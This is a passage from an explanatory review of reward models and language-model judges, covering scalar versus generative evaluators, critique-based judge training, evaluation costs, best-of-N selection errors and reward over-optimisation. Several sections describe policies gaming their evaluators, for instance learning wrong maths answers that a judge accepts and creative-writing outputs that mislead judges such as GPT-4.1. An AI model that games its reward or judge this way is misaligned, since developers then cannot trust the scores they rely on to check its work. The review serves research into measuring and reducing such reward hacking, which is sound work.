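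When the policy reasons before answering, it also earns a reward of 1 for using the required format. The factor of 0.1 scales the wins relative to this format reward, and a larger factor makes them count more. Without the format reward, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel any constant factor. Performance was stable for factors between 0.05 and 0.5 and declined above 1. Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to amplified noise, but the format reward may instead have become too small to matter.

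### Size and the base model's contribution

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compares evaluators of several sizes on seven benchmarks, three of them about creative writing. The paper's generative models and smaller simulated judges started from the same base models, versions of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The scalar models were public releases based on Llama, so the scalar and generative models were not trained on the same data.

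| Evaluator | 7B or 8B | 32B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated judge | 52.1% | 66.7% | Not tested |
| Best scalar reward model | 68.7% | Not tested | 71.8% |
| Best generative model trained on verdicts alone | 58.9% | 70.4% | Not tested |
| Generative model trained with human critiques | 63.4% | 73.0% | Not tested |

Wang, Wang and colleagues give an average of 64.8% for their 7B model, but its seven scores average 63.4%. They conclude that scalar models perform better at 7B to 8B, while generative models benefit more from greater size. On the creative-writing benchmarks alone, however, scalar models lead by only half a point at the smaller size, compared with about 5 points overall.

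Most of the benefit of size seems to come from the base model. The simulated judge gained 14.6 points between 7B and 32B without any preference training. Training with human critiques added 11.3 points at 7B but only 6.3 at 32B. GPT-5 scored 74.6% as a simulated judge, more than any trained reward model.

The evidence that scalar models gain little from size is weaker. The 70B model had different developers and training data from the best 8B model, and it had less room to improve because scalar models started from a higher score. Wang, Zhu and colleagues' experiment is a fairer test over a smaller range. Moving from a 3B to an 8B reward model improved the AlpacaEval result by 2.7 points with the scalar model and by 2.3 points with wins within the group. Scalar models may reach a limit somewhere above 8B, but finding it would require training models of every size on the same data.

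### What written critiques add

A recorded choice shows which answer someone preferred but not why. A generative model trained only on whether its verdict is right can receive the full reward despite bad reasoning, because a guess between two answers is right half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues checked how often this happens by comparing models' critiques with those of HelpSteer3's annotators. They classed the critique as flawed in 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of those from the 7B reward model RM-R1. In mathematics, where a lucky guess is much less likely, correct answers rarely came with invalid reasoning.

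The measure counts a critique as "flawed" when another language model judges that its main arguments don't overlap enough with the annotator's. That is a strong word, because two readers can prefer the same response for different and equally good reasons, and the measure would count one of them as mistaken. The researchers checked their graders against hand-made labels on only 49 examples, where the best grader in the chosen configuration was right 92% of the time.

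They used the same overlap to train a judge. A wrong verdict earns 0, and a correct one earns 1 plus a bonus if the critique makes mostly the same points as the annotator's. Most preference datasets contain no critiques, so a second model learned from HelpSteer3, which has them, to predict the bonus for the other datasets. Updating this second model during training kept its predictions accurate as the judge's critiques changed. The 7B judge averaged 61.6% without the bonus, 1.9 points lower than with it.

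The critique-trained judge was only slightly more accurate than the judge trained on verdicts alone, but the policies that Wang, Wang and colleagues trained with the two judges differed more. Four language-model judges preferred answers from the policy trained with the critique-trained judge in 52.3% of comparisons and the other policy's answers in 39.4%, and called the rest ties. The preferred policy also wrote shorter answers, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the result.

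Li and colleagues, whose EnGRICH judges did well on LitBench, repeated this method alongside their own. They used 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 had human critiques. In EnGRICH, a helper model lists the points that a good critique of two answers should cover, and a verifier marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. The bonus is proportional to

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. A critique with three matched points, one missing and one incorrect scores 6 / (6 + 1 + 2), or 0.67. An incorrect point costs more than a missing one, so the judge has less reason to invent faults. When every verdict in a group is wrong, the judge revises one critique using the marked list, without being told which answer people preferred.

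| Training of the generative judge | Qwen3-4B, average of seven benchmarks | Gemma3-12B, average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Reward for the verdict alone | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Bonus for overlap with human critiques | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

In this repeat, the overlap bonus made almost no difference, while EnGRICH added about 3 points. Some of that gain may come from a stronger model, because Qwen3.7-Max turned the human critiques into the lists that the helper learned from. But results improved steadily as Li and colleagues raised the number of pairs with human critiques from none to 12,000, so the critiques themselves seem to help.

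The improvement carried over to a policy trained with the Gemma judge. On AlpacaEval 2, the policy started at 39.6% and reached 40.5% with the verdict-trained judge and 42.8% with EnGRICH. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, the verdict-trained judge lowered the score from 84.8% to 83.7%, while EnGRICH raised it to 87.1%. These experiments show that written reasons can improve a generative judge. They didn't include a scalar model, so they don't show whether the improved judge would beat one trained on the same 60,000 choices.

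### The cost of each evaluator

A generative model uses more compute per judgment than a scalar one, and judging answers in pairs also increases the number of judgments. A group of n answers forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for eight answers and 496 for 32. The formula given by Wang, Zhu and colleagues has this quadratic growth, although they describe it as m log m for m answers, which is slower.

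The table gives the number of judgments for each prompt with groups of eight answers, and the total training time with 8B reward models.

| Reward | Judgments per prompt | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 8 | 8.2 hours |
| Generative, probability | 8 | 10.5 hours |
| Generative, wins within the group | 28 | 13.2 hours |
| Generative, wins within the group, eight votes | 224 | 15.2 hours |
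| Generative, wins over eight anchors | 64 | 10.6 hours |
| Generative, wins over eight anchors, eight votes | 512 | 11.8 hours |

Wang, Zhu and colleagues present anchors as a way to reduce the number of comparisons, but eight anchors do so only for groups of more than 17 answers. Here the anchors required more than twice as many comparisons as the full tournament, yet training finished 2.6 hours sooner. The researchers attribute this to the anchors being ready in advance, which saves time on writing answers but not on judging them. Training may also have been faster because the judge can compare an answer with the anchors as soon as the policy finishes it, while a tournament has to wait for the other answers.

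The times also depend heavily on the equipment. Eight copies of the judge ran in parallel on eight processors, and much of the judging happened during policy updates. With this setup, eight votes added only one or two hours and raised the AlpacaEval results to 40.0% for the tournament and 41.3% for the anchors. Costs would rise much more steeply for a developer who pays for each call to a judge.

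Song and colleagues' method, IRPM, avoids comparing answers during policy training. It uses recorded preference pairs to teach a generative model to score single answers, so nobody has to supply scores. For each pair, the model writes four critiques of the chosen answer and four of the rejected one, each ending in a score. A critique of the chosen answer earns +1 if its score is above the rejected answer's average, and a critique of the rejected answer earns +1 if its score is below the chosen answer's average. Otherwise, the critique earns −1. For example, if the chosen answer receives 7, 8, 6 and 8 (average 7.25) and the rejected one 5, 7, 6 and 6 (average 6), the third critique of the chosen answer earns −1 and the other seven critiques earn +1. When annotators called the chosen answer much better, the scores must clear an additional margin.

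Song and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for the Bradley-Terry probability, but training collapsed. The model could always increase its reward slightly by pushing the scores further apart, even after it had the order right. Comparing each score with the other group's average removed this incentive.

With eight answers per prompt, IRPM needs eight evaluations, while the pairwise model RRM needs 32 because it compares each answer with four others. Judging took 210 seconds per training step with IRPM and 560 with RM-R1, another pairwise model. IRPM took 22 hours longer to train than RM-R1, but training the policy took 61 hours less, so the total time was 39 hours shorter. A scalar model was still the fastest.

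IRPM, the judge that needs fewer evaluations, also produced good policies, though the test used questions with right answers. Training with IRPM raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, from 47.9% to 54.0%, a larger gain than with RRM or the scalar model Skywork. IRPM overtook RM-R1 only when Song and colleagues scored each answer four times and averaged the results, which gave 56.6% but brought the number of evaluations back to 32. Averaging helps partly because it reduces ties. The judge gave both answers the same score in 8.2% of benchmark pairs when it scored each answer once, and in 2.3% when it scored each answer twice.

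### Reward models in Taobao's product search

Developers at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, have used a generative reward model to train a customer-facing system. *SHE* (Jiao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that takes a query and a product and reasons through five steps: interpreting the query, interpreting the product, checking whether the category matches, checking whether the attributes match, and grading the product's relevance as bad, middling or good. Human labels can settle whether the last three steps are right. The two interpretations have no single correct wording, so a 13-billion-parameter generative reward model judges whether each is sound. Each of the first four steps earns a reward of 0.2 if it is right, and a correct final grade earns 1.

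Jiao and colleagues also compared this kind of evaluator with a scalar one on 13,000 samples from the live service. They measured macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each grade and averages the grades equally. Training without a reward model gave a score of 77.04. Adding a scalar model raised it by 0.27 points, and adding a generative one raised it by 0.62. The difference of 0.35 is about the size of the sampling error, and they don't specify what data the scalar model learned from. The developers also valued the written verdicts because, unlike a bare score, they showed why a step had failed.

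The stepwise method took about 1.5 times the training resources, but the reward model adds no computation to customer searches because only the policy runs in the live service. There, the policy skips its written reasoning and produces only the first token, which gives the grade. Nearly all requests take less than 0.4 seconds.

Unlike the other experiments, this one included both human raters and customers. Raters found the new results more relevant for 2,000 difficult queries. The share of relevant products rose by 3.89 percentage points for questions such as what to wear for mountaineering, and by 1.02 points for queries that required background knowledge. But when the system first went live, orders and sales fell slightly. Jiao and colleagues traced this to an earlier stage of the search engine, which supplied products that matched the query but had rarely sold.

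They changed that stage to account for personal signals and the likelihood of a purchase. In a four-day A/B test on 4% of traffic, orders then rose by 1.26% and sales by 1.48%. Those gains can't be credited to the reward model alone, because the products it helped to rank had also changed. The raters, like the annotators who checked OptAgent's simulated shoppers, had judged relevance, not whether they would buy.

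## What hard selection and long training do to a judge's errors

Researchers usually test a judge on a fixed set of outputs, but in search and training, the judge's scores determine which outputs are kept or reinforced. Best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring candidate, which may be the best one or just the one the judge overrated most. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more common, so an error the judge rarely made on the test set can come to affect everything the policy writes.

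### A good correlation and a poor choice

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested whether a judge with a moderate correlation is useful for choosing the best of four answers. Each of the 5,000 prompts, taken from Chatbot Arena, had three answers from Llama 3.3 70B and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores from an earlier project, treating the reference scores as true quality while acknowledging that they are only proxies.

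Across all 20,000 answers, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.47, which many developers would consider good enough. Landesberg then kept the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, breaking ties at random, and measured how much of the possible gain this recovered:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random choice)

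GPT-5 recovered 21.0%. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, while guessing would succeed about 25% of the time.

A judge's ratings can correlate well with readers' ratings and still lead to bad choices. Suppose a model writes four candidates for an easy request, a birthday greeting, and four for a hard one, a wedding speech in verse. Readers and a judge both rate each candidate from 1 to 10.

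| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting, readers' rating | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Greeting, judge's score | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Speech, readers' rating | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Speech, judge's score | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Across the eight texts, the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.89 with the readers' ratings, because both are high for the greetings and low for the speeches. But within each request, the scores and ratings are unrelated. The judge picks B both times, and B's reader rating is exactly average, so selection recovers none of the possible gain.

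The overall correlation mixes the ability to tell prompts apart with the ability to tell answers apart:

r_overall = √(b_J · b_R) · r_between + √(w_J · w_R) · r_within

Here b_J and b_R are the shares of variance between prompts for the judge's scores and the reference scores, and w_J and w_R are the shares within prompts. In Landesberg's data, b_J is 0.74, b_R is 0.81 and the correlation within prompts is 0.27, so the second term contributes only 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. If GPT-5 had ordered the answers to each prompt at random, the overall correlation would still have been about 0.41.

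GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores. Two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time, and nearly every prompt had a tie for the top score.

Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
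| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2's result shows that a simulated judge can choose well among answers to the same prompt. But the overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge, so it overstated this ability. OptAgent's correlation of 0.552 is also an overall figure, from simulated shoppers running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, though labelling products is a different task from rating chat answers.

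The choice of test answers can hide the problem too. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the correlation for GPT-5 rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the recovered gain from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the four serious answers. In practice, best-of-N usually draws all its candidates from one model, which makes them more alike. A pilot that drew candidates this way gave an overall correlation of 0.70 but a recovered gain of 2.2%, though it had only 24 prompts and used GPT-5.2's scores as the reference.

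Direct comparison breaks most ties, but it didn't reliably improve selection. On 7,000 pairs of answers, GPT-5 recovered 21.1% of the gain with separate scores and 61.2% with comparisons. But when Landesberg had judges compare every pair among four answers, separate scores did better. GPT-5 recovered 79.8% with separate scores and 68.6% with comparisons on 40 prompts, while GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% and 12.3% on 100 prompts. GPT-5's 79.8% is nearly four times the 21.1% it recovered with separate scores in the main test, so this small trial is a poor guide to how well it selects in general.

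Rescaling the scores doesn't solve the problem either, because any correction that keeps their order also keeps the same winner. Such corrections raised the overall correlation by an average of 23% across the five judges but left the recovered gain almost unchanged.

### Why the winner's score is too high

In the example, the judge's scores and the readers' ratings both average 6, so the judge is neither too generous nor too strict overall. But the texts it picks have scores of 9 and 5, while readers rate them 8 and 4. A text can win because it is good or because the judge scored it too high, and most winners benefit from both.

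Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a simple formula for this effect. Suppose an output's score is its true quality plus a random error that averages zero, and that both follow normal distributions. Then

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × V_q / (V_q + V_e)

where V_q is the variance of quality and V_e the variance of the error. If the two variances are equal, only half of the winner's lead over the average is real. The table applies the formula to best-of-N in that case. It measures everything from the average, in standard deviations of quality.

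| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

More candidates still give a better result, but the exaggeration also grows. Anyone who reports the winner's score as the result of the search will claim twice the actual improvement. Scoring the winner again removes the part of the exaggeration due to chance, because a second score is unlikely to repeat a lucky error. It doesn't remove a consistent error, such as overrating sentimental toasts.

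Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the exaggeration on 120 programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B wrote and judged 16 programs for each problem, and hidden tests were used to check which ones worked. The judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the true success rate for a single program, and 59 points higher for the program it picked from 16. It accepted about 88% of its picks, but only 29% of them worked, compared with 27% of programs chosen at random.

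The share of working programs hardly changed as the acceptance rate rose. It should have risen too if the judge's errors had been moderate and random, so this judge could barely distinguish working programs from broken ones. Qwen3-8B, a larger judge of the same programs, still had a difference of 38 points.

### Reward models past their peak

Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments showed that quality can fall as the score rises, whereas under their formula expected quality always rises with the score, even if by less than it appears. Human judgments throughout training would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter scalar reward model as the gold evaluator. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller scalar models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller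 models and tracked the gold model's score.

As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-N: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α / (2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

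For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so d is about 1.4 for 16 candidates, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at around 1,400 candidates and be only 7% below that peak at 60,000. Best-of-N moves past the peak slowly because each further increase in d takes many more candidates. Reinforcement learning can move much further because each update starts from the policy the previous one produced.

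Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that point.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to staleness: the policy's outputs become unlike those in the reward model's training data.

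The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preferences, and used GPT-4's choices in place of the gold score. The curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

A recent follow-up asks how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator and trained scalar models of up to 4 billion parameters on as many as 300,000 of its choices. They found that the gain in gold score grows roughly in proportion to

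√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K is larger than about log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more gain and risks over-optimisation. More data raises the limit very slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so the achievable gain rises by only 41%.

Aouad and colleagues derive this limit by assuming the comparisons are the only source of information about quality. That assumption doesn't suit a simulated judge, which has already learned something about what people like. The limit on what a judge can support depends on how good that earlier knowledge is, which the formula doesn't measure.

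In both studies, the gold evaluator was a model. Gao and colleagues noted that their curves leave out any difference between the gold model's labels and what people actually want. They also doubted their policies were capable enough to manipulate the evaluator, and warned that the curves might not hold for policies that could.

### Story judges before and after the peak

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, cited earlier in the comparison of judge sizes, applies this kind of experiment to creative writing. Its gold evaluator is Qwen3-32B, trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories from LitBench. The evaluator gives a verdict without written reasoning and agrees with readers' votes on 79% of new pairs.

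The researchers used the gold evaluator's verdicts on about 21,800 other pairs to train smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Answer-only judges learned to give the verdict directly. Reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first and earned a reward if their verdict matched the gold one. The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At each step, a policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge compared them in both orders, and direct preference optimisation made the preferred story more probable. Training skipped pairs for which the two verdicts cancelled out.

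Every ten steps, the researchers saved a set of the policy's stories. The gold evaluator compared them, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

In one set of runs, the judge and the policy both had 4 billion parameters. With the trained reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460. At those ratings, the gold evaluator would choose the earlier stories over the later ones about 85% of the time. Meanwhile, the rating from the judge used in training rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The ratings use different scales, but they moved in opposite directions, which is the pattern of over-optimisation.

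The researchers also used the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning model as a judge without training it on the gold evaluator's verdicts. The policy trained with this judge reached its peak gold rating, 542, at step 460. Judging by that step alone, training the judge seems to have done slight harm, but the peak ratings, 803 with the trained judge and 542 with the untrained one, show a large benefit. The result at step 460 is also fragile, because ten steps earlier the policy with the trained judge was ahead, 577 to 414.

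Among answer-only judges, the trained judge's policy stayed ahead of the untrained judge's throughout the comparison, and their peaks were 961 and 476.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* identifies each peak by looking back over the gold ratings. A developer without a gold evaluator wouldn't know when to stop, because the training judge's own rating was still rising as the stories got worse. The developer would have to get people to check the stories regularly or stop at a point chosen in advance, which might be too early or too late.

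Larger policies also peaked earlier. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its highest gold rating at about step 130. The 4-billion-parameter policy took until about step 320, and the two smaller ones were near their peaks when the recorded run ended. Gao and colleagues had found that policies of different sizes peaked at about the same KL divergence. Both findings may hold, because a larger policy could reach the same divergence in fewer steps.

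Keeping the policy close to its starting point didn't improve the stories either. In a separate test with an answer-only judge, the researchers reduced β, the strength of the pull towards the starting model, from 0.1 to 0.002. The peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. But these runs lasted only 260 steps, so a weak pull might still do harm in longer training.

Gold ratings also did not reflect repetition across stories, which someone who read ten of them would probably notice and soon tire of. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line. A pairwise judge compares two stories at a time, so when both begin with that line, neither gains an advantage.

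### Accurate judges that train weaker policies

Reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than answer-only judges of the same size. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak. The average difference was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Policies trained with answer-only judges also lost less after their peak, 60 points on average compared with 130.

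The same thing happened when the researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Each setting had only one run, so chance may explain part of the difference.

Two judges can have the same accuracy but make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose each picks the wrong story in 20 of 100 test pairs. One judge's mistakes are scattered, while the other's all favour stories with a surprise ending. During training, the scattered mistakes push the policy in many directions and partly cancel out. The other judge's mistakes all reward surprise endings, so the policy writes more and more of them. The 80% accuracy was measured on Reddit stories, so it is weak evidence of how accurately either judge rates the stories that the policy now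 writes.

The researchers didn't test what caused the reversal. They suggest that, because the reward depended only on the verdict, reasoning judges may have learned arguments that led to the right verdicts on Reddit stories but not on the policy's stories.

Another possibility is that the gold evaluator favours policies trained by judges like itself, since it is an answer-only Qwen3 model trained in the same way as the answer-only judges. The researchers checked this by having a different judge, Qwen3-235B, compare the best stories from the two kinds of policy on 40 prompts in each of two settings. It preferred the answer-only policy's story 17 times in one setting and 25 times in the other, or 42 out of 80 overall.

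The researchers call this result inconclusive, but it is well below what the gold ratings predict. Based on those ratings, the answer-only policies should have won about 68% of comparisons in the first setting and 82% in the second, but they won 42.5% and 62.5%. The gold ratings are uncertain too, but at least part of the answer-only advantage probably depends on the judge. No human readers compared the stories.

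In the earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, policies trained with reasoning judges got higher gold scores than those trained with non-reasoning judges. The two kinds of judge had agreed with the gold evaluator almost equally well on a fixed test after training, so this experiment also shows that a fixed test can miss differences that matter in training.

The gold evaluators may explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues' gold evaluator reasons before it scores, and reasoning judges that hadn't learned to imitate its reasoning were less effective. In both studies, the judges trained to work most like the gold evaluator did best. That resemblance helps a policy earn a high gold score, but it doesn't make the gold evaluator's preferences closer to people's.

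The behaviour that misled Liu and colleagues' gold evaluator also worked on another judge. On the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the output of a small Llama policy to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, ranking it above much stronger models. Switching to an unfamiliar model for the final evaluation would therefore not have exposed the problem. Gao and colleagues had thought their own policies too weak to attempt this kind of manipulation.

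### Answers that only look right

A judge without a reference answer can reward an output for looking right. Zhou studied this with questions that have definite answers, so a hidden check could count the judge's mistakes. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and judged its own answers. Direct preference optimisation then made the accepted answers more probable. Zhou deliberately restricted the model's reasoning when it answered, which kept its accuracy low and gave the judge many wrong answers to assess.

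| | Before training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepted | 65.1% | 90.6% |

The after-training figures in the first two rows are averages of three runs, and the last row comes from one of those runs. The policy did not get better at mathematics, but the judge accepted its wrong answers much more often. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the acceptance rate stayed almost level and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The judge's verdicts, not the training algorithm, therefore caused the inflation.

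The effect depended on how often the policy was wrong, because a policy that rarely makes mistakes gives the judge few chances to reward one. When the policy could reason at length, it got 84% of answers right before training, and the difference between acceptance and accuracy after training was only 9 points. There was no inflation on TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions on which the policy started at 89%. Zhou proves that the difference can't exceed the share of wrong answers, which is simple arithmetic, since a judge can't accept more than 100% of answers.

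With Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs, even though there was room for it.

Zhou's results also suggest that combining several models, as Karlekar and colleagues proposed for Duel-Evolve, would do little to protect against a judge's biases. Zhou tested a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that accepted an answer only when all three agreed. After the policy was trained against the Qwen judge alone, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 43.8% to 55.2%. When Zhou trained the policy against the whole panel, it rose from 41.2% to 73.3%.

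Zhou's remedy is to have the judge write down its own answer before it assesses the policy's. In a test on 128 problems, a judge told to recompute the answer and reject the policy's if unsure still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Writing its own answer first reduced this to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was still visible. On the full set of 1,319 problems, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

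Zhou also used this blind solving as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward stopped the policy from learning to produce convincing errors, but the policy's accuracy stayed almost flat.

This remedy depends on a judge that can do the task. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a judge, while the restricted policy solved about 20%. A developer in that position could use the judge's answers directly. On the harder programming problems, writing a solution first reduced the 8-billion-parameter judge's exaggeration from 38 points to 23 when it picked from 16 programs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the exaggeration grew from 59 points to 64.

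On matters of taste, a judge has no definite answer to write down before reading the output. If the task is a wedding toast, for example, the judge could write its own first, but a better toast might look nothing like it. Zhou suggests, as future work, that a judge could commit to a rubric before reading the output. This would stop the judge from changing its standards to fit a persuasive text, though the standards would still be the model's own.

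### Scalar and generative evaluators under equal pressure

None of these experiments compares scalar and generative evaluators under equal optimisation. Gao and colleagues optimised against scalar models only, as did Aouad and colleagues, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* tested only generative ones. Liu and colleagues compared judges with and without reasoning, but all the judges were generative. Landesberg and Zhou used language-model judges.

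The good results for answer-only judges may not apply to scalar models. Both skip written reasoning, but these judges compared two stories, whereas a scalar model scores each one alone, and that difference could change which mistakes a policy learns to exploit.

The AlpacaEval experiment by Wang, Zhu and colleagues came closest, but it compared only one selected checkpoint from each run, so any decline after the peak is missing from the results.

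A fair test would save both policies at regular intervals and have people compare their outputs. It would need to match the policies by KL divergence as well as by training step, because one evaluator may change a policy more per step than the other. Gao and colleagues found KL divergence unsuitable for comparing best-of-N with reinforcement learning, but it gave consistent results within a single method.

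## Fitting a judge to a small set of human judgments

If a simulated judge disagrees with people, a developer may be able to correct it with fewer human labels than the tens of thousands of choices usually used to train a scalar reward model. Developers can put the labels in the judge's prompt as examples, use them to test changes to the judge's code, or use them to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the judge's internal state as input.

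### How much the model and the prompt matter

The developer first has to choose a model and write a prompt. In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) measured how much these choices matter. They combined seven open models, 80 prompts, four temperatures and the option of judging each pair in both orders, which gave 4,480 different judges. Each judge compared pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and had to match the user's choice of the first answer, the second answer or a tie. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, and always picking the longer answer would be right 42% of the time.

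The choice of model had the largest effect. With the same default prompt, Qwen2.5 agreed with people 36% of the time at 0.5 billion parameters, 45% at 7 billion and 50% at 72 billion. The form of the verdict mattered almost as much. The best judges usually scored each of the two answers from 0 to 10, rather than naming the winner or choosing from a scale of phrases. Agreement rose when the judge saw the answers in both orders. It fell at higher temperatures and when the judge had to explain its verdict or write its own answer first. Including an example in the prompt helped large models but hurt small ones. These models are now old, and Salinas and colleagues warn that the findings could change for reasoning models.

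Finding the best of 4,480 judges also takes human labels. The researchers tried every judge on 400 pairs, then the best 1,200 on 1,200 pairs, and then the best 400 on 3,548 pairs. On 3,000 new pairs, the winner among the large models matched people 49% of the time. The largest Qwen model had reached 50% with the default prompt, on a different sample of pairs. This suggests that searching over prompts helps a developer avoid bad prompts but may not improve much on a sensible one.

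Training a judge on preferences can also make it worse at unfamiliar tasks. PandaLM-7B, a model trained to judge, scored 38% on the Chatbot Arena pairs, lower than always picking the longer answer. Salinas and colleagues attribute this to Chatbot Arena's requests being longer and more complex than those PandaLM was trained on.

### When opposite tastes cancel out

All of these judges are meant to match the preferences of people in general. Suppose 100 wedding guests choose between funny and sentimental toasts. Half pick the funny toast 90% of the time, and the other half pick the sentimental toast 90% of the time. A reward model trained on the pooled choices would give both kinds of toast the same score.

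The average also hides how well a judge serves each group. A judge that always picked the funny toast would be right 90% of the time for guests who like jokes and 10% of the time for the others. If the two groups were the same size, its overall accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing. A separate judge for each group could be right 90% of the time for both.

Suppose 60 guests like jokes, 40 like sentiment, and each guest chooses their preferred kind of toast nine times out of ten. Funny toasts then win 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the pooled choices, which gives them a Bradley-Terry score 0.32 higher than sentimental ones. Even with this small lead, best-of-N always returns a funny toast, so the 40 guests who like sentiment never get the kind they prefer.

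### PersonaJudge: imitating one person

In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict individuals' choices from decisions those people had already made. Simulated shoppers with personas are instead based on a description of a person.

The researchers took 700 conversations about helpfulness and 700 about harmlessness from Anthropic's collection of human preferences. They recruited 32 professional annotators and assigned 21 to each set, with ten working on both. Each annotator judged 100 conversations in each set they worked on, choosing answer A, answer B or neutral. The website recorded their clicks, scrolling and pauses. The annotators then watched a replay of their session and explained aloud why they had made each choice.

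For each annotator and set, 40 judgments formed a pool of examples and the other 60 were used for testing. PersonaJudge puts examples in a prompt without changing the model's weights. It first predicts whether the annotator has a preference and, if so, predicts which answer the annotator prefers. Each step draws its own one, two, four or eight examples, so a prediction can use up to 16.

The researchers tested all 64 combinations of four models, four numbers of examples and four kinds of example. The table gives the share of test judgments that each method predicted correctly. The row for each person's most frequent answer is calculated from differences reported in the paper.

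| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Simulated judge, no examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| PersonaJudge, average of 64 settings | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Each person's most frequent answer | 49.9% | 46.8% |
| PersonaJudge, recommended setting | 58.1% | 55.8% |

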